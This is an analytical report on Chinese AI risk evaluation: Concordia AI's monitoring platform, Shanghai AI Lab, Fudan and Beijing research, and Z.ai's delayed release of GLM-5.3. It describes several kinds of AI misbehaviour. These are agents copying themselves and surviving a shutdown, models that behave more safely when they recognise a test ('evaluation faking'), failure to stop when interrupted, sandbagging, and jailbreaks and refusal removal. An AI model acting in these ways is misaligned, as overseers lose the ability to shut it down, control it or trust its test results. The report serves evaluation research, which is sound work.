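### A model builder judging its rivals

Shanghai AI Lab has evaluated models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and other rivals, but none of its own appears among the 18 in the first report or the 13 in the second. The reports show how often DeepSeek-V3 refused dangerous requests, but include no results for the laboratory's own models on the same questions.

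This omission doesn't show that the laboratory treated its rivals unfairly. It published results that embarrassed Chinese developers and gave an American model the highest score for honesty, so there is no obvious national bias. The biology tests use public questions, so rivals can repeat them and dispute the results. But the laboratory designed PACEbench's scenarios, chose the weights and set the threshold. The simplest improvement would be to include its own models in every test and let an outside group run the tests.

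A more basic limit is that the laboratory has no known legal power to demand unreleased models, so it tested those already available. Developers also do not have to act on a yellow or red result. Zhou's role at TC260 could give the laboratory's methods more force, but he heads a developer himself and would then be influencing the tests that his competitors have to pass.

The 2025 results give some support to Triolo's argument that developers gain the expertise to evaluate models by building them. Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the hacking challenges with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on, so a tester who didn't understand that setting could have reported less than a third of the model's ability. The work on resisting manipulation also required the laboratory to retrain models, which an institute without training experience would struggle to do.

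However, the laboratory didn't use all of that expertise in its biology tests, where it mattered most. It tested the models under what it called "low-elicitation conditions", although it had the weights of several open models and the skill to retrain them. It could have removed those models' refusals, as a determined attacker would, and tested what they could then do. Many of the laboratory's results also relied on Inspect, software from a government institute that sells no models, so good evaluation doesn't have to come from a competitor.

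Rivals may be more willing to cooperate with an organisation that has no model to promote. Concordia AI, which helped write the original framework and now publishes its own scores, has worked with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Shanghai AI Lab could still supply the technical methods for such work while another body held the unreleased models and decided what to publish. This would keep most of the benefit of the lab's experience without asking its competitors to give it those models.

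## Concordia AI's independent monitoring of frontier models

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public website that scores Chinese and foreign models for catastrophic risks. Concordia doesn't build large models, so none of the models it scores are its own. The platform opened in late 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In its launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia called the platform the first of its kind in China.

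Concordia wanted to fill two gaps. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but these follow no common standard and nobody independently checks them. Outside evaluators run occasional tests, which don't show whether risks are rising or falling.

The platform first covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. By the summer of 2026 it also covered manipulation and included 47 models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit that July. None of the five risks concerns political content, which makes up much of the CAC's assessment.

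The launch post doesn't explain how Concordia chose individual models, and it names no funder. The choice affects the trends, because adding a company's small, cheap models to its flagships can change how safe the company looks. Funding matters because a monitor is less independent if it relies on money from a company or ministry with an interest in the results.

### From test scores to a risk index

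Concordia AI gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. The capability score measures what the model can do in a dangerous field, such as exploiting software flaws. The safety score covers behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly. A model is most worrying when it scores high on capability and low on safety.

The launch post reports changes in the risk index but gives no formula or weights, and refers readers to the full report for details. A made-up index shows how such a measure can behave. Let *C* be capability and *S* safety, both out of 100, and let the index be

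*R* = *C* × (100 − *S*) / 100.

A very capable model with strong safeguards (*C* = 80, *S* = 90) has an index of 8. A less capable model with poor safeguards (*C* = 50, *S* = 50) has an index of 25, so it is rated about three times as risky. If the first model's safety score fell from 90 to 70, its index would triple to 24 even though its capabilities hadn't changed. Concordia's formula may differ, but the designers of any index that offsets capability against safety have to choose how much weight to give safeguards.

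Concordia also plots models' capability and safety scores on a graph without combining them, and identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This method doesn't require weighting capability against safety, although each score combines several tests. Most of the models on the frontier at launch were reasoning models. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

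### The first results, in late 2025

In the year before the launch, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model has reached so far, which can't fall. It rises whenever a new model sets a record, even if other models become safer.

The percentages also depend on the starting value. A rise from 10 to 15 is 50%, while a rise from 60 to 70 is larger in points but only 17%. The figures therefore don't show that loss of control had become the greatest danger.

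The results of individual tests are easier to interpret.

| Capability test | What it measures | Result in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
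| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios | Solving problems in cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | GPT-5 scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |

In July 2025, the best model Shanghai AI Lab tested solved 25% of CyBench's hacking challenges, and the lab set the Shanghai framework's yellow line at 40%. A few months later, the top score on Concordia's platform had reached 40%. CyBench has only 40 challenges, so the increase amounts to six more solved, and some of it could be luck. But scores also rose on the other two cyberattack tests, so a real improvement is likely.

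Safeguards were uneven.

| Safety test | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio, harmful biology requests | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem, harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
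| StrongReject, 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK, honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

On SciKnowEval, one of the two biology tests, 40% of the models refused at least four in five harmful requests, but only 15% did on the other, SOSBench-Bio. A developer could truthfully advertise the first result and omit the second. The score on an index that combines the tests depends on how much weight each one gets.

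MASK measures loss-of-control risk less directly than the refusal tests measure misuse risk. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model could answer honestly and still exceed its permissions as an agent. The 50% rise in the loss-of-control index doesn't mean models became 50% more likely to escape human control.

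### Two reports in 2026

Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. Its main finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety on loss of control had stagnated, which the headline described as trends "splitting apart".

This may be partly because a developer can collect examples of dangerous biology requests and train a model to refuse them, and a tester can then count the refusals. Dishonesty can appear in an answer to almost any question, so a developer has no similar list of requests to block. Companies in China also have experience training models to refuse, since the CAC's assessment requires models to refuse at least 95% of its forbidden questions.

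On 19 July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. In a 12 August update, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is far larger than the 17–50% reported for the year before the launch. It is also surprising so soon after the May report, because better safeguards against misuse should lower a model's risk index unless its capabilities rise enough to offset them.

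Some of the increase may be real. Newer models could be much more capable, and in an index like the made-up one above, a modest weakening of safeguards can triple the result. But a new version can also change the tests, the weights or the scale. The platform had added a fifth domain by that summer, so an overall figure from 2026 would not measure the same risks as one from 2025. Even a comparison within one domain could mislead if Concordia had replaced old tests with harder ones.

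Scoring the same older model under both versions of the method would separate the effect of the new method from the effect of newer models. Suppose the riskiest model of 2025 had an index of 20 under the old method and 50 under the new one, and the riskiest model of 2026 has an index of 80 under the new method. The published index would have risen fourfold, from 20 to 80, but the change of method would account for a factor of 2.5 (50/20) and the change in models for only 1.6 (80/50). Without such a comparison, readers cannot reliably treat the 2025 and 2026 figures as one trend.

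As with Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines, crossing the threshold means more if the evaluator set it before seeing the results and tied it to something outside the index.

Concordia had good reason to update its tests. The top scores were 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber and 91.7 on vulnerability exploitation, which left the best models little room to improve, and the tests would soon have stopped distinguishing between them. However, changing the tests also makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

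### Chinese and foreign models

The clearest division in the first release was between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all other developers. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four domains and were the only ones that always scored above 80 on StrongReject. Their low indices were not due to weak abilities, since models from both companies were among those that beat human experts on the biology tests.

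Risk trends varied among the Chinese model families. The risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose sharply and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. One of the sharpest increases in loss-of-control risk came from an American family, xAI's Grok, so a developer's nationality alone is a poor guide to a model's safety.

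Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reached a similar conclusion from the platform's 2026 scores. He found that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones, but that most of the reported gap between the countries would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsored the episode, so his praise of the company calls for some caution, though Concordia had found the same two companies in the lead in 2025.

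Labenz also cited Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research group that tests how easily people can jailbreak models. Gleave found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. This supports the platform's ranking of the leaders, but it also suggests that Chinese models still trail those of the other American companies, at least in resisting jailbreaks. In the United States, the Center for AI Safety publishes a comparable dashboard, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score in late 2025, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

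Concordia also compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The most capable models were mostly proprietary, but across the full sample the two groups were similar in capability and safety. Open-weight models scored "notably lower" in biology. It is unclear from the launch post whether this refers to capability, which would be reassuring, or safety, which would be a concern.

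Users can retrain open-weight models to stop refusing harmful requests, so similar safety scores don't make the two groups equally safe. In the made-up index, a model with *C* = 80 and *S* = 90 goes from 8 to 80 if a user removes all its safeguards. The platform would be more useful if it gave each open-weight model a second score, measured after testers had tried to remove its refusals.

### What the tests can miss

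Public benchmarks let other evaluators repeat the tests, but they also let developers see the questions, which can make the risk index too high or too low. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of weapons knowledge looks more dangerous than it is. A model trained to refuse the exact requests in a safety benchmark looks safer, but it may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Readers cannot tell from the index alone in which direction it is wrong.

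A model could also score well on refusal tests by refusing harmless questions along with dangerous ones. CAICT and the CAC both check for this, and a monitor of catastrophic risk could do the same by including ordinary biology questions that a student might ask.

Most of these benchmarks require only sending questions and reading answers, which anyone with an account can do. This makes it practical to compare 15 developers without negotiating with each of them. But an ordinary account normally gives access only after a model's release and no view of a closed model's internal activity.

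The results also may not reflect how a finished product behaves. Chinese companies often add a monitor that cuts off a conversation when it turns to a forbidden subject, so a test of the underlying model could show weak safeguards even though the company's chatbot would block the same request. Labenz found that Chinese regulators and researchers pay more attention to the service people use, while American safety researchers ask what an open model could do in anyone's hands. The platform is closer to the American approach, so its scores are more useful for judging a downloadable model than a particular company's chatbot.

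### How independent is Concordia?

Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework, so its platform is not a fully independent check on the laboratory's ideas. Concordia and the laboratory both treat cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control as priorities, and both use BioLP-Bench and questions from WMDP. Both also found that OpenAI's o4-mini beat human experts at finding laboratory mistakes. This shows that the result can be repeated, but if BioLP-Bench measures danger poorly, both evaluators have made the same mistake. The two projects were both on the programme of SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety 2026* event in Singapore.

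The organisation also has close ties to the people who shape AI safety policy and research. Its head, Brian Tse, sits on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* with Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, two leading figures in CnAISDA. Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop for more than 20 specialists on building international agreement about safety testing.

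Concordia AI hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, which has strong central government backing. Prominent figures at the 2026 forum included Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs TC260's safety group. Concordia has also worked with Z.ai on a risk framework for open models, so it advises a developer that a monitor of Chinese AI should be assessing.

These relationships give Concordia expertise and an audience, but they could also make it reluctant to embarrass a partner. The published results show no obvious favouritism. The first release reported sharp rises in risk from the models of several major Chinese companies, and two American companies had the best results. Still, having another group rerun a sample of the tests would be the best protection against bias.

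### What an outside monitor adds

Concordia's clearest advantage over CAICT is that it regularly publishes results that name the model families. CAICT keeps most of its benchmark scores anonymous, and a company that expects a bad score can decline to enter, which wouldn't keep it out of Concordia's comparisons.

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab both name the models they test, but only Shanghai AI Lab competes with the models' developers. Concordia also tests the same developers' models repeatedly, so it can show whether a developer has improved.

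Concordia can also test models from companies that don't answer surveys, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both were among the four companies that didn't respond to the latest survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute grades developers mainly on their policies, disclosures and research. Published policies matter, but they don't show how often a model refuses a dangerous request.

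Concordia publishes the platform in Chinese and English, so readers in China and abroad can consult the same scores. Labenz saw no sign that the authorities had made publication difficult. This may be partly because the platform compares models on risks related to weapons and cyberattacks and leaves political content to the CAC.

The platform's influence depends on whether anyone uses its results. A customer could choose a model with better safeguards, or a developer could fix a weakness before a rival advertises it, but Concordia can't make either happen. Only the CAC has regulatory power, and it could use the public scores to ask any company whose model refused fewer than half of harmful biology requests to explain the result before its next launch.

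## Research at universities and the Beijing safety institute

Researchers at Chinese universities and at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance write new tests, while Concordia AI mostly runs tests that others wrote. Some of these researchers study whether a model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards. In the United States, much of this work began in small non-profits. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution found no comparable sector in China, where universities do this work.

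### Two models that copied themselves

In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. Many international statements on AI safety treat self-replication as a red line, because people could struggle to shut down a system that keeps making copies. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models that year and reported that the models could not copy themselves.

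In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They needed models they could run on their own machines, because a copy of a system built on OpenAI's o1 would still have depended on OpenAI's servers and so would not have been separate.

The researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands, read the results and plan three steps ahead. They told the system to make a running copy of itself on the same machine, and then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a working copy running separately from the original. This sometimes took more than 30 steps. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten.

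With so few trials, Qwen's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%, and Llama's from 19% to 81%. The experiment shows that both systems could do the task, but it does not establish how reliably they could do it or whether Qwen was better at it.

Neither model ever refused. One system failed because it shut down the program running its own model after identifying a possible technical conflict. In three of Llama's trials, the system never produced a plan that would have worked even if a person had carried it out.

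Pan and colleagues also ran two demonstrations that were more alarming. In one, the system told its copy to make another copy. In the other, a person had arranged in advance for the system to receive an instruction to copy itself when someone tried to shut it down, and a copy survived the shutdown. The second is evidence about what a malicious person could do with such a system, but it doesn't show that either model would try to avoid shutdown on its own.

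### From copying files to surviving in the world

The main objection to the study is that the researchers supplied nearly everything a runaway system would have to obtain for itself. They gave the system they tested its goal, its own files, permission to use the machine and enough computing power for two copies. The main trials used eight Nvidia A100 chips, although the group had first got the experiment working on two less powerful computers. Outside a laboratory, a system trying to survive would have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, and avoid notice while it ran.

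Every extra step lowers the chance of success. If a system copied itself successfully 90% of the time, but had only a 30% chance each of getting into an outside computer, keeping the copy running and going unnoticed, it would succeed overall in about 2% of attempts, assuming the chances are independent. The 30% figures are made up, but they show why a high score for copying is weak evidence that a system could survive. The group's warning that such systems could form "an AI species" goes far beyond its evidence.

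The study is still useful as a check on the companies' tests. Pan and colleagues say they mostly followed OpenAI's and Google's method and improved only the part that handles planning, yet they succeeded with models that ranked lower on public leaderboards. A later paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), suggests that the results differed partly because earlier evaluators tested separate skills that self-replication might require, while the new work tested the whole task. The companies and the Fudan group could therefore both have reported their results accurately.

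Both models that Fudan tested are now old, and Shanghai AI Lab has since added self-replication to its regular tests. New experiments would be more informative if they measured the steps Fudan left out, such as obtaining computing power.

### Models that recognise a test

The same Fudan group then found a problem that affects almost every safety score. During a standard test, QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test, and then behaved more safely. The researchers called this "evaluation faking".

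In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the term as a change in behaviour that a system makes by itself after recognising signs of a test, and that affects the result. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Human writing contains many descriptions of people behaving better when watched, and a model trained on it may simply have learned the pattern.

The researchers tested 17 models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, and StrongREJECT has 313, which the researchers combined with a role-play jailbreak. They repeated the tests in eight settings that varied the clues the model received. In some settings it received none, and in others it received a full description of the test or a memory of its five most recent test exchanges.

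The researchers used another model to record whether the reasoning mentioned a test. They checked this monitor against 400 examples they had labelled by hand, and it was right on 95% of them.

These are some of the StrongREJECT results. The first figure is the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, and the figure in brackets is how often it recognised a test.

| Model | No clue | Full description of the test | Memory of earlier test exchanges |
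|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% (0%) | 12% (8%) | 8% (2%) |
| QwQ-32B | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) | 58% (60%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% (9%) | 100% (59%) | 99% (38%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) |

The smallest models hardly ever recognised a test. Across the experiments, reasoning models recognised one in 16% more cases than other models. In the May 2025 version of the paper, which the researchers revised in 2026, giving systems a simple memory made them 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised their safety scores by 19%.

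Recognising a test doesn't always lead to safer behaviour. With a memory, DeepSeek-R1 recognised the test in 92% of cases but handled only 7% of the requests safely. Recognition in this setting was also not fully spontaneous, because the instructions encouraged models to consider whether someone was assessing them. With those instructions but no memory, R1 recognised the test 55% of the time.

When the researchers left the memory in place but falsely told Mistral that this was not a test, it recognised the test in only 6% of cases but still handled 72% of the requests safely. It may have been continuing a pattern of refusals in its memory, in which case part of the "memory effect" does not come from recognising a test.

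### What recognition does to a safety score

Recognising the test can raise a model's safety score by at most the share of cases in which the model recognises it. The increase is that large only if the model would otherwise have answered unsafely in all of those cases. Qwen2.5-72B scored 72% with no clue and recognised the test 9% of the time, so its score without recognition would have been between 63% and 72%.

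That error is tolerable, and it was smaller for most of the 17 models. The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every case, but a model may react to a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that newer models appear to recognise tests more often. For a model that recognises half its tests, the same calculation would allow an error of up to 50 points.

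Fan and colleagues expect tests of ability to underestimate models instead, because a model can perform below its ability but rarely above it. If a model seemed both safer and less able in testing than it really was, both errors would make its score on Concordia's risk index too low.

Evaluators could respond by publishing the recognition rate next to every safety score and making test questions look more like ordinary use. The Fudan group also found signals inside the models that were closely linked to evaluation faking. These signals may eventually reveal what the written reasoning leaves out, and evaluators can look for them in any open-weight model.

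### ForesightSafety Bench and its 94 risks

Zeng Yi's Beijing institute has tried to cover far more risks than the Fudan group or Shanghai AI Lab. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower risks, and reports results for 22 models.

| Layer | Areas | Narrower risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 7 | 35 | Privacy, crime, false information, hate, sexual content, physical and psychological harm, risky behaviour by agents |
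| Extended | 5 | 35 | Robots, scientific research, social behaviour, the environment, catastrophic and existential risks |
| Industrial | 8 | 24 | Sectors such as finance, healthcare, law and infrastructure |

The researchers used established test sets where they could and wrote new ones to fill gaps. For the new sets, safety specialists wrote the first examples, a language model produced variations and people checked them. The largest has 3,403 scenarios in which a robot receives a dangerous instruction. Another tests whether a model stops when a person interrupts a task that it has a strong incentive to finish. The main judge of the answers was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was also one of the 22 models tested.

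The 18 models in that comparison gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of direct requests involving familiar content risks, except for one version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which did so for 12%. The newer tests produced much higher figures and very different rankings.

| Model | Failed to stop when interrupted | Unsafe answers about seeking power | Followed dangerous robot instructions | Catastrophic risks, average |
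|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 10% | 58% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 43% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17% | 93% | 68% | 68% |

The first two columns both concern loss of control, yet GPT-5.2 has the worst possible score in one and the best possible in the other. Doubao, a ByteDance model, has nearly the reverse. The catastrophic-risk tests, including the one on seeking power, present a scenario with a question, so they measure what a model writes about a situation. A model can give all the right answers about human control and still carry on with a task after someone tells it to stop, and a single score for loss of control would hide that difference.

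The self-replication questions have the same limit. Qwen2.5-72B, which copied itself in nine of Fudan's ten trials, gave unsafe answers to all of the questions. GPT-4o did too, although nobody outside OpenAI could copy it in the way Fudan required, because its weights aren't public.

### Reading the high scores with care

Some of the most alarming figures may reflect the tests more than the models. When the researchers asked directly about pharmacy, all 13 models in that comparison gave unsafe answers to between 51% and 63% of the questions, though their safeguards differ greatly elsewhere. Such similar results suggest that many of the questions were fairly harmless or that the judge was too strict. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 41 questions.

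Across the science tests, some models gave fewer unsafe answers when requests included a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers fell from 25% for direct requests to 2% with a jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 23% to 52%. The researchers used five well-known jailbreak templates, which developers can train their models to recognize, so a low rate with a jailbreak shows that a model can resist these templates but not necessarily new ones.

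This benchmark's sandbagging test, like Shanghai AI Lab's, partly measures obedience. In one scenario, the model is instructed to give weaker answers to users of a free service. Fan and colleagues excluded such cases from their own definition of faking because the developer has asked for the change.

Tong and colleagues also argue that specialised reasoning ability can weaken safety. They compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning. Under attack, Speciale gave harmful answers to 45% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 10% for the base model. But Speciale did better on catastrophic risks, averaging 37% to the base model's 56%. These results are mixed and come from only one pair of models, so they can't establish a general rule.

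At least two numbers in the table are probably wrong. The failure rates for interruption are percentages, but the entries for Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5, 0.11 and 0.09, look like fractions. If so, these models failed about 11% and 9% of the time, rather than 0.11% and 0.09%.

The benchmark is most useful for identifying risks that other Chinese evaluators test little or not at all, such as a robot following a dangerous order. Its list of risks is stronger than many of its measurements, which fits the division of labour between Beijing and Shanghai that Paul Triolo described in the collection by Graylin and colleagues.

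Zeng's group also wants its work to influence policy. Tong and colleagues call for mandatory safety thresholds and a global early-warning system. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report with similar aims for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. According to Concordia AI, they proposed shared testing tools under the United Nations and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the proposals seem to have had more support from experts than from political leaders.

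### The Tsinghua safety hub

Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. The university listed the launch ceremony and an international research symposium in its news for 21 July. The college's dean is Andrew Yao, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Most public information in English about the hub comes from Labenz, who attended the launch. Speakers said they wanted it to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which bring safety researchers together in one place. They also mentioned a hub in Singapore. They had counted about 16 such centres worldwide and wanted theirs to join the best by sending students abroad and hosting foreign residents. The founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

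The research presented that day drew openly on the work of foreign evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Personnel exchanges could teach Chinese students testing details that published papers leave out, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something.

### How much of the research is new?

Chinese researchers also work on alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend), safeguards, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In May 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities and institutes opened a shared platform for this work. Its three parts cover attacking models, defending them and inspecting their internals, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

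Labenz compared recent Chinese papers with Western ones and found close counterparts for most of them:

- **Alignment.** The starting point of *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (March 2026) is that a model can give acceptable answers while its internal representations remain out of line with human values. American alignment researchers have long worried about the same gap.
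- **Interpretability.** In *SafeSeek* (March 2026), researchers look for a general way to find the "safety circuits" inside a model, the parts responsible for its safe behaviour.
- **Safeguards.** A talk at an event linked to the Shanghai conference described models made of many specialised parts, called experts. The speaker proposed to isolate dangerous knowledge in certain experts and then switch them off or remove them. AE Studio, an American company, had developed a similar idea with Anthropic.

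The safeguards idea would be especially valuable in China. If a developer removed the dangerous parts of a model before publishing its weights, users could recover less by retraining it. But Labenz could not find a paper behind the talk, so nobody outside the project can check whether the method works.

The evaluation studies also draw heavily on existing methods and models. The Fudan group adapted OpenAI's and Google's method for self-replication and used existing benchmarks to study evaluation faking. The Beijing institute used an American model as its main judge. This borrowing makes results easier to compare, and repeating a foreign experiment on Chinese models is worthwhile in itself. However, a Chinese test based on a foreign one can have the same weaknesses.

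Most of the new contributions are in experimental design. Fudan tested self-replication as one complete task, then measured how each kind of clue changed the behaviour of 17 models. The Beijing institute wrote its own test of interruption after finding no standard one for long tasks. Work on robots may be another strength. Labenz pointed to a 2025 study of attacks on models that control robots and a follow-up on defences six months later.

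He found less originality in ideas about what values an AI should have. Throughout his trip, he asked researchers whether anyone had tried to base a model's character on Chinese philosophy, and none knew of such work. Most preferred clear rules that a model reliably follows. One professor said his own generation were all engineers who had never really studied philosophy.

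## Chinese developers' own testing and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

Outside evaluators in China usually get a model on the day of its public release, while its developer can test it earlier with full access to the weights and can postpone the release. In August 2026 Z.ai, the Beijing company previously known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

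### More hacking skill than Z.ai expected

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer has a trained model practice tasks and rewards it for success. Some of these tasks involved finding security flaws, so Z.ai meant the model to improve at that. But in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The largest gains were in exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes these gains as unintended.

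Defenders mainly need to find flaws so that they can repair them, while attackers also need to exploit them. Z.ai published results for both.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
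| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. Z.ai ran each task once, so chance could easily move the score by almost two points, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 is only 0.7 points. The exploitation results are more informative. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym attacks as GLM-5.2, but fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

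These are the company's own figures, though it described its methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work. It ran GLM-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting and set no time limit for CyberGym. The company removed the software's revision history and blocked most of the internet to stop the model from looking up answers. It is unclear which Anthropic model the comparison scores belong to, because the model card lists Fable 5 while eWeek attributes the same scores to Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards, which could lower its scores on hacking tests.

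Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to test its systems on real software. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects after experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates. It describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, which would be much more serious.

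### Two weeks of evaluation and hardening

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and began offering it through its coding products and online interface, delaying only the release of the weights. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model's more sensitive attack functions in controlled environments.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). DeepLearning.AI reported that vetted security partners took part in the safety evaluation, but the model card names no partner or outside evaluator.

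Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai manager, said the company had added two weeks of "comprehensive" safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Nine days later the model card still contained no results from that evaluation. It had the capability scores but no refusal rates or jailbreak tests, and nothing on biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders therefore know what GLM-5.3 could do before the hardening, but not how much harder it became to misuse. Z.ai could have shown this by publishing the share of malicious requests the model refused before and after the two weeks.

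The company also never said what finding would have made it wait longer, so a reader can't tell whether GLM-5.3 passed a test or the time ran out. Two weeks of testing can still uncover faults worth fixing, even if the release date is already set. Under the Shanghai framework, a developer with a model in the yellow zone should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. Z.ai did both for two weeks, then gave up control over access.

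### What remained after the weights came out

Z.ai's request filters and monitoring work only on its own servers, and users can retrain a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used it after release.

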